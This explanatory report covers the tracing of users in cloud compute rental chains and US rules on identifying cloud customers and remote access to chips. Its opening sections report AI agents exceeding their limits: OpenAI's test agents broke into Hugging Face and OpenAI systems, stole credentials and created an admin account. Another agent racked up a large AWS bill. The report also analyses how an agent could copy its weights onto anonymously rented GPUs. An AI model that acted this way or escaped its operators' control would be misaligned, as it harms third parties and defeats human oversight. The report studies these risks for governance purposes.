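Hugging Face removed the intruder about two and a half days after the first secrets leaked, without knowing who it was. It closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. This protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents, which were running on OpenAI's systems. On July 19, six days after losing access to Hugging Face, agents in OpenAI's tests were still breaking into more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

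Only OpenAI could stop the agents, and it took 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert to begin doing so. During that time, an agent created a new administrator account, which staff deleted early the next morning. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20 and reported all work with that family of research models shut down by July 23, but on July 29 it found one more version still running. It could have acted much earlier. Staff had looked into the June 27 alert and let the run continue. After an outage in early July, they took the affected software server offline, but they resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents were on the internet the next day.

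OpenAI has since built Control Room to carry out halt orders within seconds. Its August report also set a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The slow response to the September escape came less than a month later.

According to Willison, OpenAI discovered the link when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Nobody had identified OpenAI by tracing the attack from the victim back to the user. OpenAI's report adds that when the two companies spoke, Hugging Face's evidence already contained the hostname, or network name, of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

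The hostname alone couldn't show who was behind the attack. The agents had broken into that server, and a stranger who had done the same and attacked Hugging Face from there would have left the same name. In that case OpenAI would have been another victim. The hostname still justified a phone call, and OpenAI had been in touch on July 17. OpenAI's report doesn't say whether Hugging Face had found the hostname by then. If it had, a more specific conversation that day could have identified the agents three days sooner.

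The evidence about the days of confusion is less independent than the evidence about the attack. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore ends before either company started looking for the other. The sources for the following week are OpenAI's account and Reuters' reporting in Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. Reuters' sources agree that the companies first discussed the matter around July 20, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting had "several inaccuracies" but did not name them.

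### Other people's accounts

In a July 28 update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read data in the other two. They also used public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots, but did not break into any accounts there.

One of the four accounts was on Modal, a New York company that rents out computing capacity, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). Modal runs its customers' code in containers. One customer had published a web address that let anyone on the internet run code in its containers. The agents used it, took full control of the customer's container and attacked Hugging Face from there. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said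 that the platform itself was not compromised.

The agents used rented compute only as a staging post. The models ran on OpenAI's systems throughout, and neither company has reported that anybody resold GPU time. Any lessons from the incident about rental chains therefore concern identifying the user.

Modal could identify its customer and presumably stop the one container. It could not have identified the actual user from its customer records, because the agents never signed up with Modal. A complaint from Hugging Face would have led to a customer whose only fault was leaving a service open. Few others could have identified even that customer. The container held a copy of CyberGym, an older benchmark by the Berkeley researchers who made ExploitGym. One of them, Jingxuan He, said he didn't know who had set it up (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face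 Hack* (2026)).

The best evidence about the user was in the container, from which Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs while fighting the intrusion. These helped it reconstruct about 17,600 actions. A passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* shows that the logs included submissions to a test, ExploitGym. An investigator who recognized the submissions would have had a short list of suspects, since few organizations run ExploitGym on their own unreleased models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI came forward, says the company suspected a framework for security research but did not know whether the model behind it was a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody can download.

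The storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents had found the login in a public archive of leaked text. To the service, this would have looked like a customer logging in, perhaps from an unusual address. The agents also found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, so Hugging Face had the same difficulty with its own users. In each case the provider's records correctly identified the account holder, who did not know what was happening.

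The term "end user" fits this case awkwardly. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and the agents that chose each step have no legal identity. The useful party to identify is the organization that ran the agents, because it could stop them and can be held responsible.

### An agent with its operator's cloud account

An agent can also rent machines openly, on an account its operator has given it. In May 2026 a hobbyist told an agent to scan DN42, a private network that enthusiasts run to practice internet routing. The agent started five virtual machines on Amazon Web Services (AWS), each with 48 processors, and ran up a bill of $6,531 in about 24 hours, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*. Cross estimates that a server costing $10 a month could have done the work. This is a secondhand account of a small case.

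Whenever its setup failed, the agent ran the whole setup again and left duplicate machines running, which accounted for much of the cost. Nobody had set a spending limit or required a person to approve purchases. The operator noticed the charges after about a day and shut the agent down, and AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

In this case the operator was easy to identify because they held the AWS account, which AWS could have suspended at any time. DN42 members noticed the heavy traffic and tried to intervene, but they controlled neither the account nor the agent. They tried to exhaust it with misleading replies, but the agent continued.

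The prepaid balances on Vast.ai and Akash would have limited the bill. At that day's average rate of about $272 an hour, $100 would have lasted 22 minutes. Jobs stop when the balance reaches zero, even if nobody has noticed a problem or knows who the user is. However, this also stops customers who forgot to top up, and it doesn't stop an agent that can pay for more time.

### Can an agent rent GPUs for itself?

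The investor Haseeb Qureshi argued in 2026 that crypto wallets and permissionless GPU networks are already enough for a rogue AI to copy itself. There would then be no operator's account to close. The first part of the argument is partly right, since neither a wallet nor an Akash lease paid from one requires identification.

Qureshi's route avoids identity checks, which used to be an obstacle for AI models. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself: getting resources, taking its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on new machines and keeping the copy running. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine groups in their hardest versions.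 Models could rent machines from cloud providers, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that lasted.

The weakness in lasting deployments that RepliBench measured in 2025 is a poor guide to what current models can do. OpenAI's July statement refers to newer tests by the institute behind RepliBench, in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, could increasingly sustain long, many-step cyber operations. The attack is stronger evidence about persistence than either set of tests because it happened on real systems whose owners were trying to keep intruders out. Hugging Face found that the agents' working environments were short-lived and each started from scratch, yet the agents rebuilt their tools and continued for days.

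Neither the newer tests nor the attack covers Qureshi's full sequence, though. The agents borrowed computers to relay traffic and run small programs, but they did not have to earn money, rent GPUs or run a model on them. OpenAI's report describes the theft of credentials, test answers and source code, but no attempt by the agents to copy their own weights.

### Weights, memory, bandwidth and price

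A wallet doesn't help an agent obtain weights that its developer keeps private. The agent would have to steal them, or persuade or trick somebody into handing them over. To guard against this, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage after the attack and began changing the encryption keys. An agent running on an open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle because anybody can download the weights. Such models can do serious security work. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to analyze the attack after commercial models had refused to process the attack data.

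The next constraint is memory. A model needs roughly as many bytes of memory as its number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone. That would fill 42 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. It would fit on four of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, but with little room to spare, so a server with eight is more realistic. Storing each weight in half a byte halves the requirement but somewhat reduces quality.

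Splitting the model among gaming PCs in different homes doesn't work very well. The parts have to exchange data for every word or part of a word the model produces, and home connections are slow compared with the links inside a server. An agent would therefore need one of the larger machines on the market. There are fewer of these than gaming PCs, and their owners watch them more closely.

Bandwidth matters most when the weights are copied. Moving 1,000 gigabytes takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes at one gigabit per second, and about 22 hours at a tenth of that speed. The largest single file in OpenAI's account of what the agents took from Hugging Face was 731 megabytes, roughly 1,400 times smaller. If the weights are private, the transfer also gives the developer a chance to detect the theft. For an open-weight model, the transfer is an ordinary download that nobody has reason to object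 to.

The copy then has to pay for its GPUs. At the $5 an hour per B300 that a channel partner quoted for a large order, eight chips cost $40 an hour, or $960 a day. The money spent on the DN42 scan would keep such a copy running for just under a week. After that, it would have to earn money, steal it or find a sponsor. On Akash, a sponsor could pay directly into the job's escrow.

Supply is limited too. About half of Akash's 249 GPUs were idle in June 2026. Even if all the idle ones were B300s in groups of eight, they could run only about 15 copies of the model. The real number must be far lower, because the network's GPUs vary and are spread over many providers. A smaller model would fit in more places, and an agent could also look on marketplaces such as Vast.ai and Clore.ai, which accept crypto.

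Qureshi's claim is therefore about right for a small open-weight model with some money in its wallet, but premature for a large private one. Even a small copy would be harder to deal with than the agents at Hugging Face, which OpenAI could stop because they all ran on its machines. A copy that rented its own GPU on Akash would have no such company behind it. Like any other tenant there, it could change providers and pay from a wallet with no name attached.

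## The proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers and resellers

Vast.ai and Akash can serve renters whose names they don't know because no general US law requires them to ask. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The rule appears never to have taken effect, but its text shows how a government tried to assign the duty to identify users to particular parties in a rental chain.

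### Checks above a computing threshold

The idea of applying banks' identity checks to computing power predates the proposed rule. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require checks on any customer whose total use passed a set number of operations, the multiplications and additions that a chip performs. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train, so that the checks would affect only a handful of customers. The provider would collect incorporation papers, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and a short account of what the computing power was for, and would look into subletting where relevant.

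They argued for regulating rentals on the grounds that a government can't take back a chip after export, whereas a provider can restrict or shut off rented computing power at any stage and knows how much each customer uses. This argument is strongest when the provider runs the control plane and weaker when an owner leases out bare-metal servers, as in the five-party chain above.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, of which Heim was also lead author, gives providers four roles: securing AI models and data against theft, keeping records of who rented what, verifying customers' identities and their claims about their jobs, and enforcing rules by limiting access. To enforce a rule, a provider can close the customer's account, stop only the job of concern, reduce the customer's computing power or charge a fine.

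Verification relies largely on data that providers already have. The bill alone gives an upper limit on the size of a job:

operations ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds rented

If a tenant rents 200 GPUs for 30 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the GPUs can perform at most about 5 × 10²³ operations in total. The tenant cannot have used them to train a model that needed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. The owner can work this out without knowing who the tenant's own customers are.

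A provider can look for signs of large-scale training: thousands of chips that stay busy at a steady rate, regular data exchanges between servers, and little traffic to the internet. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that a provider list which of its hardware setups could train a frontier model, record what known jobs look like on them, and ask the customers who rent them to declare what they are doing. The provider would then investigate jobs that don't match the declaration. Asking the customer first would catch many of the false alarms that an automatic classifier produces.

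Customers can evade a threshold by splitting up their work. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers broke up their deposits. An AI developer could train a model in stages at several providers and stay under the limit at each. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends that providers also measure how fast a customer uses computing power, which remains high at every stage. Providers could also compare records, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share.

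### What the Commerce Department proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, proposed the rule. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can obtain records. Foreign resellers make this easier because they may not track who their customers are.

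The rule would cover infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of raw computing capacity on which customers run their own software. This includes virtual machines, bare-metal servers and free trials. The identity checks would have no threshold, unlike those in Egan and Heim's scheme, so they would apply even to a foreign customer who rented one GPU for an hour.

Each American provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect a name, an address, the source of payment, an email address and a phone number. It would also record the IP addresses that customers log in from, with dates and times. For a company, it would have to identify the beneficial owners, meaning people who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25% of it. If five people each own a fifth, none meets the ownership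 test, and the provider would have to work out who is in control.

Providers could verify this information with documents or by other means, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Their programs would have to state when they would refuse, restrict or close an account they could not verify. If the provider found that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, it would have no further duties for that account.

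An American provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own program for identifying customers. The provider would collect information about that program, certify it to the Commerce Department every year and act on evidence that the reseller wasn't following it. The department would also receive a list of each provider's foreign resellers, which an investigator could use to identify the companies between an American owner of the hardware and its foreign users.

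Providers would file separate reports on the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider that knew a foreign customer's transaction could result in such training would report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and how the customer protected the model's weights. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later notices. It defined knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts.

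The Commerce Secretary could also impose "special measures" that prohibit or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using or reselling American cloud services for cyberattacks. The measures could also cover all customers in a country where a significant number of people did so. Before acting, the Secretary would consult other departments and weigh the effect on legitimate business.

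| Action | Time limit in the proposed rule |
|---|---|
| A provider gives the department a copy of its own or a reseller's identification program | 10 days after a request |
| A provider reports a large training job | 15 days after the transaction, or after learning of it |
| A provider passes on a foreign reseller's report of such a job | 30 days after the transaction |
| A provider drops a reseller that it knows hasn't fixed its failings | 30 days |
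| Providers have to start applying a special measure | No earlier than 180 days after the decision |
| A special measure expires unless the department extends it | 365 days |
| A provider may discard identity records | 2 years after the account closes or was last used |

The introduction to the rule contradicts one of these limits, because it has special measures taking effect 30 days after publication.

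A provider would not need an identification program if it ran an approved program to deter abuse. It would have to watch for warning signs, respond to them and train its staff. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider shared threat data with other companies and voluntarily helped the police. The exemption would not cover reports on AI model training, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

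### Two executive orders and a repeal

Both parts of the proposal rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Donald Trump used this power in Executive Order 13984, which he signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. It told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers and let it impose the special measures. Joe Biden used the power again in Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI, which added the training reports and the duty to make foreign resellers check their own customers.

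Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025. This removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports but did not affect the 2021 order, which still supports checks on direct foreign customers.

It is less clear whether the 2021 order covers resellers' customers. The order asked for rules on verifying any foreign person who acts as a "lessee or sub-lessee", and a reseller's customer is a sub-lessee in the ordinary sense. The Commerce Department could argue that this wording is enough. A company challenging the rule could answer that Biden would hardly have needed the 2023 order if the 2021 one already covered those customers. The proposed rule lists the 2021 order among its legal authorities but not the 2023 one, which would help the department a little.

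The public had until April 29, 2024 to comment on the proposal. It is not known to have become a final rule by December 2026, and a proposed rule is not binding. The department has since turned to export controls for remote users. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

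### Four parties in the rental chain

Under the proposal, an American provider is any US person that offers any IaaS product. A foreign reseller is a foreign person who has opened an account to provide the service to someone else. These definitions fit conventional cloud companies well but are harder to apply to the chains described above.

| Party | If American | If foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Company reselling a US neocloud's machines | Provider | Foreign reseller, which the neocloud must supervise |
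| AI startup subletting surplus servers | Probably a provider | Foreign reseller only if it opened the account to rent the servers out |
| Host on Vast.ai | Probably neither | Neither |
| Provider on Akash | Probably a provider | Neither, unless it rents its machines from a US provider |

A Singapore company that rents twenty servers from an American neocloud and sells containers on them is clearly a foreign reseller, so the neocloud would have to make it verify its customers. If one of those customers is itself a reseller, the Singapore company would have to identify it, but the rule may not require anyone to make that second reseller identify its own users. The department's explanation describes a foreign reseller as a company with an account at an American provider, and the second reseller's account is with the Singapore company.

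An American AI startup that sublets surplus bare-metal servers is offering IaaS, even if it normally sells something else. It would need an identification program and would have to notify the Commerce Department before it accepted a foreign customer. The proposal would save it some work by letting it adopt the server owner's identification program by agreement. A foreign developer that leased servers for its own training and sublet them a year later is harder to classify, since it didn't open the account to rent the servers out. If the developer hides the sublease, the owner has no reason to treat it as a reseller.

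An inference startup would be a provider if customers could upload their own containers. It probably wouldn't be one if customers could only send requests to models the startup had chosen, because the definition requires that customers can run their own software.

Vast.ai is an American company that offers IaaS, so it would have to verify foreign renters, and an email address and a $5 deposit would no longer be enough. The renter's account is with Vast.ai, so the host is best understood as Vast.ai's supplier. An American host could still worry that the duty applies to it too, because it publishes an offer on the marketplace and the proposal has no exception for hosts. There may also be a gap for machines abroad, because the identification duty applies to services that an American owns or that operate in the United States. The student in Brno owns his gaming PCs, and they are in the Czech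 Republic. The Commerce Department would presumably answer that Vast.ai owns the service even though it doesn't own the machines.

**A provider on a token network.** An American who rents out a server on Akash offers IaaS with no company in between. The ledger would show the provider the tenant's wallet address, which the proposal accepts as a payment identifier, but the provider would also need the tenant's name, address and phone number before opening an account. An Akash lease begins before the two sides exchange any details, so the provider would have to turn off automatic bidding or accept only wallets whose owners someone has already checked. A provider in Germany with its own machines would have no such duty, though its bids would appear in the same list.

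If the Cayman Islands foundation named in the Console's privacy policy operates the Console, the foundation might count as a foreign reseller, because the Console rents from Akash providers on behalf of other people. This would apply only to leases with American providers. The proposal doesn't seem to cover validators or the developers of Akash's software, because they don't offer machines to anyone.

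### Accounts and jobs

The proposal would require providers to act against accounts, and sometimes against a reseller's entire business, but no clause requires them to halt an individual job. Under the rule's text, a provider with evidence that a reseller has no working identification program must take steps to close the reseller's account. This would also cut off customers whom the reseller had identified correctly. In its explanation of the rule, the department also describes a narrower measure, closing the accounts associated with an attack.

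Training reports would not stop a job either. They would be due within 15 days, the customer would not have to wait for a reply, and a short training job could finish before the report arrived. *Governing Through the Cloud* noted in 2024 that no explicit US authority required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused.

The exemption comes closest to imposing a duty to respond to complaints. A provider with an approved deterrence program would have to treat a notice from a victim as a possible warning sign and respond appropriately. If Vast.ai had such a program, it would have to treat the complaint from the company in Lyon this way. Possible responses include monitoring, contacting the customer, suspending the account and calling the police. The provider could also decide that no response was warranted, and the proposal sets no deadline for that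 decision.

The proposed rule would make a reseller more likely to have a user's name on record when investigators ask, but it would not necessarily make identifying the user faster. The ten-day deadline applies to the document describing how a provider checks its customers, and investigators would still have to request the customers' records through the usual legal process.

### The case against identity checks, and the replies

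Cost is the most concrete complaint. The Commerce Department estimated total costs of between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because the department didn't know how many companies resell cloud services, so its count of providers ran from 25 to 1,837, most of them small. It expected an average company to spend 274 hours, or almost seven working weeks, learning about the rule, writing a program and putting it into effect. That would be a minor burden for a large neocloud, but an American renting out one server on Akash would probably stop. Both would face the same maximum civil penalty, the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction.

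Checking each customer would take about 20 minutes. The startup in the five-party chain could check all 200 of its customers in 67 hours. If half of Vast.ai's 120,000 customers were foreign, checking them would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. Software could do much of this more cheaply, but even a check that cost a few dollars would be a large expense for a customer who deposits $5. Supporters can point out that banks run such checks on a huge scale, but preventing financial crime is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion on it worldwide in 2022.

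Privacy is a harder objection to answer because most of the people checked would have done nothing wrong. A provider would have to keep their addresses, payment details and login history for two years after they left, and anyone who broke into its systems could steal those records. The department tried to limit this risk by not requiring national identification numbers and by restricting access to employees who need the records. It also asked for ideas on how to verify customers while revealing less about them. An accreditor like the one suggested above for Akash wallets would do this, though it would then hold the sensitive records.

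Customers may also move to suppliers that the rule doesn't cover, as some companies argued when the department asked for early comments in 2021. The proposal leaves out several kinds of supplier, including foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, which it doesn't treat as American providers. It also wouldn't have covered Megaspeed, which didn't resell an American cloud. Egan and Heim recommend that governments agree on common standards, as they have for banking, where an intergovernmental body publishes a list of countries with weak controls.

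This objection matters more for small jobs than for large ones. A developer who needs tens of thousands of chips has few suppliers to choose from, and Akash can't replace them. If each of Akash's 249 GPUs performed 10¹⁵ operations per second without a break, the network would need almost 13 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A hacker who needs one server can switch to a foreign marketplace in minutes. The proposed identity checks would therefore have worked least well against hackers, their main target.

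Determined criminals can also use forged papers or pay a real person to open the account. Several companies told the department in 2021 that identity checks would fail for this reason. A borrowed name is especially hard to detect because the documents are genuine and the proposal requires information only about the customer and its owners, not about who will use the machine. Supporters can fairly reply that false identities take time and money to obtain, and that the payment trail and login addresses remain useful even when the name is false. Providers would also have to explain how they stop people who fail verification from opening new accounts, which would make it harder to return quickly after an account is closed, at least to the same provider.

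There is little evidence on how much abuse the proposed rule would prevent, and the Commerce Department could not put a figure on its benefits. Banking history suggests that the rule would do little without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, few US banks complied with their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

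A computing threshold would remove most of the cost and much of the privacy problem, but it would also exempt nearly all the rentals in which hacking is likely. It would not have covered the Modal container from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it would not cover the single eight-GPU server that a copy of a large open-weight model might need. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss dangerous models that need little computing power, and would leave these to other safeguards. They also want providers to check that customers are legitimate legal entities, so that an AI system can't rent machines for itself. But with a threshold at the level of GPT-4's training, a small copy could be running long before that check applied.

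The Commerce Department decided against exempting small companies, reasoning that attackers could use even a small unregulated provider to reach critical infrastructure. *Governing Through the Cloud* takes no position on checking every foreign customer, but notes that critics, citing a US telecommunications advisory committee, consider such checks ineffective against cyberattacks. Its own proposals cover only the few companies that can train frontier models.

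## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

Since November 19, 2026, a BIS rule has required companies that supply advanced AI chips to data centers abroad to consider who will rent them. If a large amount of the computing power will go to companies from China or certain other countries, the supplier needs a US license, even if the chips never enter China. BIS's 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers apparently never took effect.

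### Why renting was outside the export rules

US export controls cover the movement of goods, software and technology across borders, but a GPU in Malaysia does not move when an engineer in China logs in to it. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS took a similar view of software and did not count it as an export when foreigners used a program on an American server but could not download it. A data center could therefore rent out chips to customers in countries to which nobody could ship the same chips without a license.

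Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. This raised doubts about whether the requirement still applied, and on May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance confirming that it did. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners, wherever the customers operate. So in mid-2026 a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could buy a rack of GPUs only if the exporter had a license, but it could rent one without a license.

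Chinese companies rented AI chips on a large scale. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, INF Tech rented 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in Indonesia, and the Chinese company Tencent secured $1.2 billion in contracts for 15,000 more through Datasection, a Japanese provider. By August 2026 a US agency was mapping these legal rentals, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had drawn attention to them.

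Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that went from the House to the Senate and would treat certain forms of remote access as exports themselves. BIS instead attached the new license requirement to the hardware and made it depend on who would use the hardware remotely. Wiley Rein reads this as narrowing the 2009 position considerably without entirely overturning it.

### What needs a license

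The new control, section 744.24 of the US export regulations, applies to exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. The supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. TPP, total processing performance, is the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. The embargoed countries include China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. Below, "Chinese-owned" means any company that meets this headquarters test, since China is the country at issue in practice.

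"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposal, so it covers a company that deliberately avoids finding out. The published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also tells data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and to look for owners or controllers in the listed countries, including those behind other companies. A data center that records only a reseller's Singapore address has probably not done enough. The control covers both direct and indirect access, so it still applies when a reseller stands between the data center and a Chinese-owned user.

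The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster explains that sites count as linked if a network, which can consist of "digital links", lets them operate as one by pooling resources, sharing work and keeping copies of the same data. Without this provision, an operator could stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

The license requirement can also arise long after a sale. Under US export rules, a change in what an item is used for can count as a transfer within a country, even if nobody moves the item. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later starts providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-owned customers, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license, even if they had no part in the original purchase. US export rules often exempt foreign-made products with a small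 share of US content, but a company cannot rely on that exemption here if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of the prohibited use.

Data centers that provided this much computing power to Chinese-owned companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The wording requires them to have the license by then, not just to have applied for it, so meeting the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS works. BIS reviews applications case by case. This may be more lenient than its policy on chip sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China, for which it kept a presumption of denial in January 2026.

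### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

TPP of one H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

chips at the threshold ≈ 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
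| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 577 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs (GB200 NVL72) | 2,880,000 | 4 racks; a fifth exceeds it |

The large rentals are far above the threshold. At 36,000 TPP per chip, INF Tech's 2,300 GPUs come to about seven times the threshold, Tencent's 15,000 to 45 times, and the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia to 108 times. Akash would total about 9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, even if all 249 of its GPUs were B200s, and those GPUs are spread over dozens of independent providers.

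The limit applies to computing capacity at any one time, whereas Egan and Heim's proposed threshold for identity checks counted the total computation used. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 760 H100s running continuously would take about 4.2 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's AI order. A Chinese company under the limit therefore can't train a model with that much computation in any useful time.

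It can still do a good deal of harm. The weights of the hypothetical trillion-weight model from the discussion of self-copying agents take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. They fit on 13 H100s, and two eight-GPU servers leave some room to spare. A hacker needs only one copy of the model, and a customer with 760 H100s could run 47 at two servers each.

### A Malaysian data center with two sites

Suppose a Malaysian company owns data centers in Johor and Cyberjaya and filled both with H100s in 2025. A Singapore reseller leases 700 GPUs at each site and rents them all to one customer. The customer is also registered in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

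Seven hundred H100s total about 11.1 million TPP, so the customer is just below the threshold at each site. Whether anyone needs a license depends on how the sites are connected and who else rents there.

| Arrangement | TPP that counts | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The two sites run separately | 11.1 million at each | No |
| The sites are networked to work as one | 22.1 million | Yes |
| The sites run separately, and another Chinese-owned customer rents 64 H100s in Johor | 12.1 million in Johor, if the two customers count together | Probably |
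| A company with no Chinese parent rents all 1,400 for its own use | 0 | No |

The reseller knows that one customer has 1,400 GPUs at two sites, but it may not know the customer's parent company unless it searches ownership records. The Malaysian company knows how its sites are connected but sees only the reseller's name on both leases. If it asks the reseller who the customers are and gets no answer, renewing the leases is risky, because deliberately failing to find out can count as knowledge.

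The check becomes harder if the two sites have different owners. Each owner sees 700 GPUs leased to a reseller and has no reason to think the other site matters. The customer could connect the sites into a single cluster, using its own software over an encrypted link. The phrase "digital links" might cover this, but neither owner would know about it, and the reseller would know only if the customer told it.

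Training one model across distant sites is slow because the GPUs have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model across them is much easier, since each copy can answer requests by itself. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and serve its users from all of them without crossing the threshold anywhere, unless the way it distributes the requests makes the sites "linked". According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move their training to China and run their models abroad.

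As the third row of the table shows, it is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer from a listed country or to all of them together. BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" from a listed country and in others to "companies". Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power for Chinese-owned customers separate from everyone else's, which makes most sense if all those customers count together. In that case, an owner needs one running total covering the Chinese-owned customers of every reseller in the building. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how computing power is added up to be central issues in the public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

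If the Malaysian company wants to add more H100s, a separate control in the same rule applies. It requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Malaysian company must therefore apply for a license for each purchase of new chips, while an American company with a data center in Malaysia need not, unless it plans to serve Chinese-owned customers above the threshold.

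### The January 2026 rule and its list of remote users

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already asked for the names of remote users in a narrower setting. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, moved certain sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The policy covers chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and the MI325X.

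To get this treatment, the exporter must describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which must be rigorous enough to keep military users and other prohibited parties from accessing the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who would rent the chips as infrastructure and who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out the chips, it must not share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not disclosed in the license, unless BIS agrees.

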